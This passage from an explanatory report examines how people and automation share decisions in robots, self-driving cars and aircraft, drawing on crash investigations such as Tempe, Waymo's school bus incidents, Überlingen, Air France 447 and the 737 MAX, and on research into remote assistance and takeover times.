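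The table gives results for two real robots using PaLM 2. One worked in an office kitchen, and the other took several steps to sort three toy foods according to a person's tastes.

| | Kitchen | Sorting food |
|---|---|---|
| Target for correct plans | 85% | 75% |
| Correct plans without help | 62% | 41% |
| Correct plans with help | 87% | 76% |
| Tasks completed without help | 51% | 38% |
| Tasks completed with help | 76% | 74% |
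| Tasks in which the robot asked for help | 67% | 92% |

The method met both targets, but the robot needed a person in 92% of its attempts to sort three toys, so it would not save much labour. In the kitchen, the arm also failed to carry out some correct plans, for instance because it can fumble an object. The guarantee does not cover these failures, or mistakes by the robot's vision or by the person who answers. Ren and colleagues assume that the person always chooses correctly, which is hard to accept given the evidence on automation bias.

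*LBAP* (2024), a follow-up, aims to reduce how often the robot asks for help by combining the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each action is feasible. The robot then doesn't need to ask about options it can't carry out. Today's language models are also far better than those of 2023 and would probably need less help with the same tasks. But some of the uncertainty comes from ambiguous instructions. If a person says "the bowl" when there are two suitable bowls and would be happy with only one of them, even a perfect model has to ask or guess.

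### Asking before it is too late

Lee's ideal robot asks for help only before an irreversible or unsafe step, whereas the method that Ren and colleagues use counts all wrong plans equally. Putting a toy doughnut in the wrong place and heating a metal bowl in a microwave are each one error, so a robot could meet its 85% target and still make most of its mistakes where they do permanent damage. The user could raise the target to 99.9%, but the robot would then also ask for help with harmless choices, such as where to put the doughnut.

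A better design would set a strict target for irreversible steps and a loose one for the rest, if the robot could tell which was which. This is difficult because irreversible steps are rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 is irreversible, and the robot has a detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 steps, it will raise about 50 false alarms and one correct one. Someone who has approved 50 harmless steps in a row is likely to approve the next without looking, so the detector must raise very few false alarms for the correct one to be useful.

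Engineers can avoid part of the prediction by listing actions that are hard to undo in any circumstances, such as turning on an oven, cutting something or pouring out a liquid. A robot could always ask before doing these. The list will miss actions that are harmful only in some situations, such as putting a glass down on a sloping table. Lee's other complaint also applies, because a robot whose job is cutting vegetables cannot ask before every cut. For that job, people have to approve the knife, the board and the area around them in advance, and let the robot make each cut without asking.

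### Help from a distance

Warehouse companies already use human oversight as a service for robot decisions that can wait. When a robot arm cannot work out how to pick up a parcel, it pauses, and a remote operator looks at the problem and responds. Plus One Robotics, which sells such a service, says in *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* that its operators respond within 2 to 5 seconds and fix more than 98% of problems. Somebody has to walk over to the robot for the rest. Among 60 robots at five customers, the operators helped with 3.8 million of 250 million picks, or about one in 66. At that rate, a robot making 10,000 picks a day would need help about 150 times. If each pause lasted 5 to 10 seconds, the robot would stand idle for 13 to 25 minutes a day.

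These robots requested help far less often than those in the kitchen experiment, partly because picking up parcels is a narrower job. The job also suits remote help, because a paused arm harms nobody and a wrong answer usually means one more attempt. Plus One Robotics argues that warehouses will keep needing people because the parcels keep changing. Manufacturers redesign their boxes for the holidays, packaging falls apart on the belt, and a worn suction cup may cause failures that an operator recognises before any software detects them.

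All of this information comes from the seller, and its savings figures are hard to reconcile. The company says 300,000 interventions cost $15 million with local staff and $750,000 with remote operators, a saving of $47.50 each. At that rate, 3.8 million interventions would have saved about $180 million, but the company reports saving nearly $5 million in 2023. The two calculations may rest on different assumptions about how many of those interventions would have needed a local worker. The figures cover cost and uptime but not injuries, which in a warehouse depend on the fast layer.

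There is even less evidence on humanoids. Plus One Robotics points out that viewers of the manufacturers' videos often cannot tell which movements the robot made by itself and which a hidden operator controlled, and suggests looking for clues in the companies' job advertisements. The difference affects safety as well as marketing. Losing the connection does little harm when an operator is choosing the next box for a standing robot, but a walking robot that is being steered can be left in the middle of a step and must then keep its balance without help, as the Unitree robot did in its 12 trials.

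### Surgical robots

Surgical robots fit neither layer well, because in ordinary use they make very few decisions. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified image from inside the patient and moves a pair of handles. Small instruments copy the movements at a reduced scale, while software filters out the surgeon's hand tremor. The instruments do not move unless the surgeon does. Because the surgeon is in continuous control, the robot resembles the remote arms of the 1960s more than a supervised machine.

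It also means that the surgeon handles the urgent decisions that a factory leaves to sensors. If an instrument nicks a blood vessel, the surgeon is already operating, so they can see the bleeding and respond at once. Stopping the robot does not make the patient safe, because the vessel would keep bleeding while the team waited for an engineer. Staff therefore stand at the operating table, ready to remove the instruments so that the team can continue by hand.

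ISO 10218 does not apply to surgical robots. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes medical robots, service robots that the public can approach and consumer robots for the home, so it would also exclude a kitchen robot like the one in Ren's experiment. Surgeons have operated with robots for more than two decades, and randomised trials have compared the results with ordinary keyhole surgery. Those trials test a surgeon using a more precise tool. They do not measure how safely a surgeon could supervise a robot that chose its own cuts, since that surgeon would be watching rather than operating, and might be no better prepared to take over than a driver who has been reading a book.

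## How do self-driving cars divide decisions between people and software?

Carmakers have given three different answers to the question of what a person should do while software drives. The person can watch the road the whole time, look away but stay ready to take over, or have no part in the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls these Levels 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. (At Levels 0 and 1 a person drives with some help or none, and at Level 5 software could drive anywhere a person could.)

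| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | Driver | Software | Software |
| Who deals with a sudden hazard | Driver, perhaps helped by automatic braking | Software | Software |
| Who takes over at the system's limits | Driver, often without warning | Driver, after a request | Nobody on board; the car reaches a safe state by itself |
| Role of the person in the car | On the loop | Out of the loop until the car makes a request | Out of the loop |

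A system's level describes what the manufacturer expects the person to do, not how well the software drives. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a Level 2 system, so drivers have to supervise it constantly, no matter how rarely it makes a mistake.

### Level 2: watching all the time

The 2018 crash in Tempe is a well-documented case in which constant watching failed. The car was an Uber prototype whose safety driver, like a Level 2 driver, had to watch the road and step in unprompted. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, at night, when Elaine Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at 45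 mph (72 km/h). The table combines the NTSB's times with some from *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg, but never identifies her as a pedestrian or predicts her path |
| 1.5 | It treats her as a stationary object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.5 to 1.2 | It identifies a moving bicycle on a collision course and drops the plan |
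| About 1 | The driver looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The software alerts the driver that the car is slowing down |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) and kills her |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it started tracking her from scratch, so it did not recognize that she was moving into the car's path. When it finally detected the danger, it did not brake hard. Uber had restricted emergency braking because the car tended to brake erratically, and had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The design relied on the driver for the part of the job that people do worst, which is preventing a crash in the last second or so.

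The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second, and Herzberg was roughly 110 metres ahead when the software first detected her. Firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car in 29 metres. If the driver could see her as early as the sensors did, and needed one second to move a foot to the brake, that left about three seconds to decide. But a driver supervising the software expects the car to brake, and may spend part of those three seconds waiting to see whether it does.

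The NTSB found that this driver was looking down towards her phone for much of the trip, and Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention because they trust a machine. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Arizona's oversight of testing as another contributing factor.

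Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The crash shows what happens when engineers treat the driver as a replacement for automatic braking. It does not show how often ordinary Level 2 drivers fail, because a driver watching television is an extreme case and a Level 2 car on sale today would normally keep its automatic braking and monitor the driver's eyes. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking system available while its own software was driving, so that an inattentive driver would no longer be the only protection.

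### Level 3: ten seconds to respond

At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film, so the manufacturer has to plan for the driver to respond slowly. The main international rule is UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020. It covers cars that drive themselves on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited self-driving to traffic jams. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes.

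Under the regulation, a car that reaches its limits first asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. After at least 10 seconds without a response, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it turns on its hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 metres per second squared and comes to a stop. It may begin this manoeuvre sooner if it has a severe fault. The car must also monitor whether the driver is still available to respond.

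At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The software must therefore keep driving safely for about 19 seconds, and more than half a kilometre, after it signals the driver to take over. Sudden obstacles leave less time, so the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve to avoid them without waiting for the driver.

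So the driver's takeover is not time-critical in this design, provided the software works. If the driver responds too late, the car makes an unwanted stop instead of hitting whatever prompted the request. In the earlier calculation for older drivers who were reading, about 1% had made no input after 10 seconds. Their cars would begin to stop, possibly in a motorway lane with fast traffic behind. That is a poor safe state, but much better than driving on with nobody in control.

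Giving a Level 3 driver more time to take over does not help if the software fails to detect an obstacle, as in some of Wang and Zhou's recordings. The software will neither brake nor request a takeover, and the driver is allowed to look away. A Level 2 driver might notice the obstacle. Level 3 is therefore safer than Level 2 only if the software misses fewer hazards than a Level 2 driver, who is supposed to watch the road but often does not.

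UN regulators have since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving that also covers driverless cars. It relies on manufacturers to document why their systems are safe and does not prescribe one takeover sequence for every car.

### Level 4: asking someone far away

A Level 4 car cannot rely on its passengers to take over, because they may be asleep or unable to drive. When it meets something it cannot interpret, it can contact a worker in an office, perhaps thousands of kilometres away. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the worker gives advice while the car controls its own steering and braking.

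Most of what the public knows about how self-driving vehicles divide decisions between people and software comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the company's remote workers to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. If no one replies to a truck's request, the truck must still stay safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

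Motional's letter describes the process in most detail. Suppose one of its robotaxis is blocked where passengers are getting in and out of other cars. The robotaxi stops and asks a centre in Las Vegas for help, sending information about the scene and a proposed plan. A worker there can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get round the blockage. The car checks its surroundings again before it moves, and stays where it is if something is in the way. If the worker cannot solve the problem, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone to it.

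Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, uses a looser arrangement. According to its letter, a car may request advice even when it could confidently carry on, and it usually resolves the question before anyone answers. The software assigns each request to a worker from a pool who has the right training. The worker replies within "a matter of seconds" and then waits for a request from another car. Workers may check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. Nobody watches a particular car throughout its journey, and the software alone handles collision avoidance.

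When a stopped car needs a worker's approval before it can move, that worker is what Baum and Laux call a gate. Waymo's workers are usually not gates, because the car can settle most questions without them. Both designs have the same fast and slow layers as a warehouse robot.

### How long the connection takes

In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff compared the replies and some later correspondence. One of their main concerns was the delay in sending information between the car and the worker.

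| Company | One-way delay (thousandths of a second) | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140; 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 from car to worker, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, apart from an unused tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
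| Zoox | 333 at worst | No |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time, so a remote driver would always be steering from an outdated picture. At 10 mph, Tesla's maximum for remote driving, the car would travel only 1.3 metres. According to Tesla's letter, staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and only after they have tried everything else. Remote control is meant for moving a stranded car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it.

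These delays matter much less when a remote worker is advising a stopped car. Waymo's overseas workers receive information a tenth of a second later than its American ones, while reading the scene and replying takes seconds. Markey's office concedes that no research or federal standard establishes how long a delay in remote assistance is dangerous. Its stronger argument is that a connection can fail completely, and the companies then rely on the car to find a safe place to stop without help.

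The office also criticised Waymo for basing about half of its remote workers in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local American road rules and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events.

### How often do people help?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive help. Motional came closest, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but these figures show the mix of requests, not their number. Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen and that the raw number would mislead because its cars resolve most requests unaided. That is a fair objection to publishing the number of requests alone, but Waymo could address it by also publishing how many requests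 a person answered and how many answers changed what the car did.

The number of questions matters because even very accurate workers make many mistakes if they answer enough of them. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in early 2026. If one ride in ten needed a person's answer, and 99.9% of the answers were right, workers would give about 40 wrong answers a week. Both rates are invented, and without the real ones, nobody outside the company can tell whether workers give wrong advice every week or about once a year.

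Companies and critics also disagree about whether these workers are drivers. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its service does not rely on remote drivers, because the software decides whether to use the workers' advice. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even without a steering wheel. He suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help.

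The Level 2 label doesn't fit a remote worker well, because a Level 2 driver watches continuously and can brake, while the remote worker sees one scene and answers one question. But Koopman is right that reading a signal is part of driving. If the car acts on the worker's reading, its safety depends on that worker at that moment, whatever the company calls the job.

### A wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident that shows what can happen when a self-driving car has plenty of time to ask a person for help. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, while three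 other cars drove past.

The Waymo then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The software had correctly stopped the car, detected its uncertainty and referred the decision to a person while the car was in a safe state. The person answered a simple question wrongly. The car could have waited as long as the bus did, and it would have obeyed the law by doing so.

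The NTSB is still investigating why the worker answered "No". Markey's office wondered whether the worker lacked an American licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely, because the worker was in Michigan and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car passed it, so a delay of a fraction of a second should not have changed the answer. Workers may also feel pressed for time even when the car can wait. Waymo said in its letter that it judges them on speed as well as accuracy. Workers who make a mistake immediately lose their certification and have to retrain, which gives them a strong reason to be careful but does not improve their view of the bus.

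All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when a worker suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in it, but much less so when the car sends the worker a question its software cannot answer, because it then has little basis for rejecting the worker's answer.

Waymo could reduce this risk by requiring a second worker to agree before the car acts on a report that the signals are not active, since the car may drive towards children crossing the road if that report is wrong. One worker's answer would be enough to make the car wait, because wrongly saying that the signals are active delays it by only a minute or two. If each worker were wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes were unrelated, both workers would be wrong only once in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because both would be looking at the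 same images.

Eleven days later, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo hit her. Waymo says the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the collision, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). The decision to brake could not wait for a remote worker, and even the software could not prevent the collision at that speed. Federal agencies are investigating this crash too.

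### The other school bus incidents

Most of what is known about the earlier incidents suggests a software fault. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

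In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes moved off when they should have kept waiting for a school bus. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and it put clearing the road ahead of the rule to wait.

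Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company filed a recall on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Baum and Laux would call this kind of fix asynchronous correction. The update was finished eight weeks after the first known incident, and the cars carried passengers throughout that time.

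The Austin school district, which had recorded 19 violations, wanted something faster and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked whether the company would comply. Shepardson reports that Waymo refused, although the district said that five of the violations had happened in November, after an earlier software update. Such a limit would not have required anyone to react quickly or interpret an image correctly. Waymo would have lost some business for a few hours each school day, a modest cost while nobody knew whether the repair worked.

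It is still uncertain whether the software update worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the company said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

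NHTSA's inquiry is meant to find the cause of the later school bus incidents. It will need to distinguish cars that moved off by themselves from cars that moved because a worker gave a wrong answer. The November update addressed the first problem, but in the Austin case of 12 January the car waited correctly until a worker told it the signals were off.

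## How do aircraft divide decisions between pilots and software?

The Waymo in Austin could have waited for the school bus for as long as necessary, but an aircraft in flight has to keep moving. How long its pilots have to decide depends on what has gone wrong. If their destination airport closes while they are over the ocean, they can compare other airports, check the weather and ask their company for advice. If another aircraft is on a collision course, they may have half a minute, and a fighter pilot diving toward the ground may have less than four seconds.

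Some aircraft software gives pilots instructions, some acts but lets pilots override it, and some switches itself off and leaves pilots to fly the aircraft. Nearly all of it is conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote rather than learning from data. Its accident record is still relevant to AI, because a pilot surprised by the software has the same few seconds to respond either way.

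### Software instructs and pilots act

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. It estimates the time to a possible collision by dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. At cruising height, it announces the traffic about 48 seconds ahead so the pilots can look for it. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb". Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each would then be 16 kilometres apart. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

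In the basic collision-avoidance design, the aircraft takes no evasive action until a pilot moves the controls, which makes the pilot a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The design assumes the pilot will respond within 5 seconds. At the standard avoidance climb of 1,500 feet per minute, a pilot with 35 seconds available gains about 750 feet by responding in 5 seconds, but only about 375 feet after taking 20 seconds to decide.

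On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board, many of them schoolchildren, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. One controller in Zurich was working at two desks, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone line and the visual part of his conflict alarm. He noticed late that the aircraft were converging. The German accident investigators reconstructed what followed in their 2004 report.

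| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces nearby traffic on both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev keeps descending |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
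| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people die |

The controller's radar did not display the TCAS advisories, so he did not know that the Boeing was also descending. The Tupolev's crew did not break a clear rule. The investigators found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional one.

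The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, clarified in 2003 that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller stops trying to change that aircraft's path.

This rule makes sense even if the software's judgement is no better than the controller's, because TCAS coordinates the manoeuvres of both aircraft. Descending would have kept the Tupolev clear of the Boeing if the Boeing had not descended too. But the controller had not coordinated the two manoeuvres, so a sensible human decision on one aircraft undid TCAS's plan for both. The rule keeps the pilot in the loop but leaves little to decide except whether the manoeuvre would create another danger, such as hitting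 a mountain. Some newer airliners go further and let the autopilot fly the advisory while the pilots watch.

### Software acts and pilots can override

A warning cannot help a pilot who is unable to respond. In 2016, a student flying an F-16 fighter made a turn of more than 8 g, which drained the blood from his brain and made him pass out. His jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. As Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery*, the student was less than four seconds from a fatal crash when the aircraft automatically rolled upright, pulled into a 5 g climb and levelled off.

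The software that saved him is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide from a group building open-source versions for smaller aircraft, describes its two parts. A monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a crash is highly likely, the monitor triggers an avoidance controller, in effect a special autopilot, which levels the wings and pulls up. Control then returns to the pilot. According to Defence Blog, the pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the manoeuvre.

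The designers gave the system three requirements, in strict order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger. If it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off.
2. Do not interfere. It must stay inactive unless a collision is imminent, so that pilots can fly low or in close formation.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The system's purpose comes last because a wrong pull-up close to the ground could kill a pilot who was flying safely. The VAIL guide also points out that pilots switch off systems that keep interrupting them. With this order, the system will sometimes do nothing when it could have helped, so that it very rarely acts when it should not.

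The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives totals of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, but the company makes the F-16 and so has a stake in the figures. Both counts of pilots saved already exceed the ten lives that, according to Shapiro, the Air Force had expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service.

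Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. In the student's case, the Air Force judged this from a recording of his cockpit display. The crash record provides evidence that doesn't depend on such judgements. The VAIL guide reports that F-16s had not flown into the ground in more than eight years since receiving the system. Before that, such crashes caused 75% of F-16 deaths. In flight tests, the system also made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, at 95% confidence, which is one reason to have the system act only when the pilot would otherwise almost certainly die.

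The US Navy will fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week. Avoiding the ground suits automation unusually well because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and climbing is nearly always the right response for a powerful fighter. Airliners and small aircraft climb less steeply, so a version for them has to choose whether to climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

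### Software hands back control: Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left for a rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because its speed readings no longer agreed, and the flight controls dropped into a mode without their normal protection against stalling. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.)

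The 2012 final report by the French accident investigators, the BEA, describes an aircraft that was flying level and needed no sudden change when the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. The crew could have held a standard nose angle and engine power while working out which readings to trust. Correct speeds were back on the displays within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled in less than a minute. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either co-pilot mentioning it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

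The warning became misleading. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the software treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid and stopped the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

Drivers in takeover experiments usually have less than ten seconds, while these pilots had more than four minutes. They never understood that the aircraft had stalled, so more time would not have solved the problem. Bainbridge's concerns about lost practice and the missing mental picture apply here, but the design of the warnings also mattered. The BEA concluded that the warnings and training together did not reliably produce the behaviour the designers expected, and it recommended more practice in hand flying at high altitude. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so the handover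 could work, but it relied on a response that pilots gave often but not always.

### When the automatic action is the hazard: the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, so they tend to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

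On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down shortly after takeoff. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In its safety assessment, Boeing rated an MCAS activation at the wrong time as a "major" failure, two steps below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, pull back on the control column, correct the stabiliser and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure to switch off its motor. In a 2020 report, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. MCAS could tilt the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees,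 so it would have tilted it about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten.

The assumptions look reasonable until one compares them with what the crews faced.

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement | Both crews also had a shaking control column that warned of a stall, and warnings about speed and altitude |
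| They would correct it promptly | MCAS could start again five seconds after a pilot's correction, and did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight |
| They would follow the memorised procedure | The Lion Air crew did not switch off the motor. The Ethiopian crew did, about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, but could not then turn the stabiliser by hand |

Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the Lion Air crash. The Ethiopian pilots knew of it from instructions issued after that crash, and they switched off the motor as those instructions required. But they had left the engines at take-off power, and at high speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that they could not move the hand wheel. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

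In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the NTSB explained how the assessment had gone wrong. Boeing had tested pilots' responses by making the stabiliser move in a simulator, without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. That fault also set off other alarms, which the test pilots never met. The crews therefore had to deal with several problems that seemed to conflict, rather than the one clear problem given to the test pilots.

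The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, require Boeing to reassess every case where it had assumed MAX pilots would act immediately and correctly, this time accounting for the combined effect of all the alarms. It recommended the same for other airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing such assumptions, with help from specialists in human behaviour, and to set standards for displays that help pilots see which fault matters most.

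The automatic action itself created the emergency, so better displays would not have removed the cause. Auto GCAS also takes control from the pilot, but it switches off when it detects unreliable sensor data. MCAS acted on one sensor without checking it against the other, and left the pilots to correct any mistake. Before letting the MAX fly again in 2020, the FAA required MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. It may now activate only once for each real event, and a pilot must always be able to overcome it with the control column. Pilots can still override MCAS, but their safety no longer depends on doing so within a few seconds.

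### One pilot awake in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have also proposed using automation to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. They argue that cockpits are already so automated that, with some new systems, procedures and training, this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The change could reduce the number of pilots on flights that now carry three or four.

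The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to examine the idea. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One concern was sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking, which earlier studies had found can last up to 35 minutes.

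To test this, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) put five two-pilot crews in an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*). The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit. For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire long after the first officer had been woken as planned.

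The crews took about the same time over the urgent steps, pressing the fire button after an average of 1.0 minutes when one pilot had just woken and 0.9 minutes when both were fully awake. But one woken pilot did not consider himself fit to act, so his captain had to do both jobs. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, though they were not allowed coffee or snacks. Rutten and Fischer had wanted to test ten crews under both conditions but could not recruit enough. Five crews are far too few to show that sleep inertia does no harm, especially since the sleepers had been awake for about four minutes when the fire started.

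Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested slower decisions in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*. Nine crews flew two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator, one with a seriously ill passenger and one with two hydraulic failures. This time the captain was the resting pilot and waited awake in another room. Once called back, the captain was supposed to only observe for the rest of a 15-minute recovery period.

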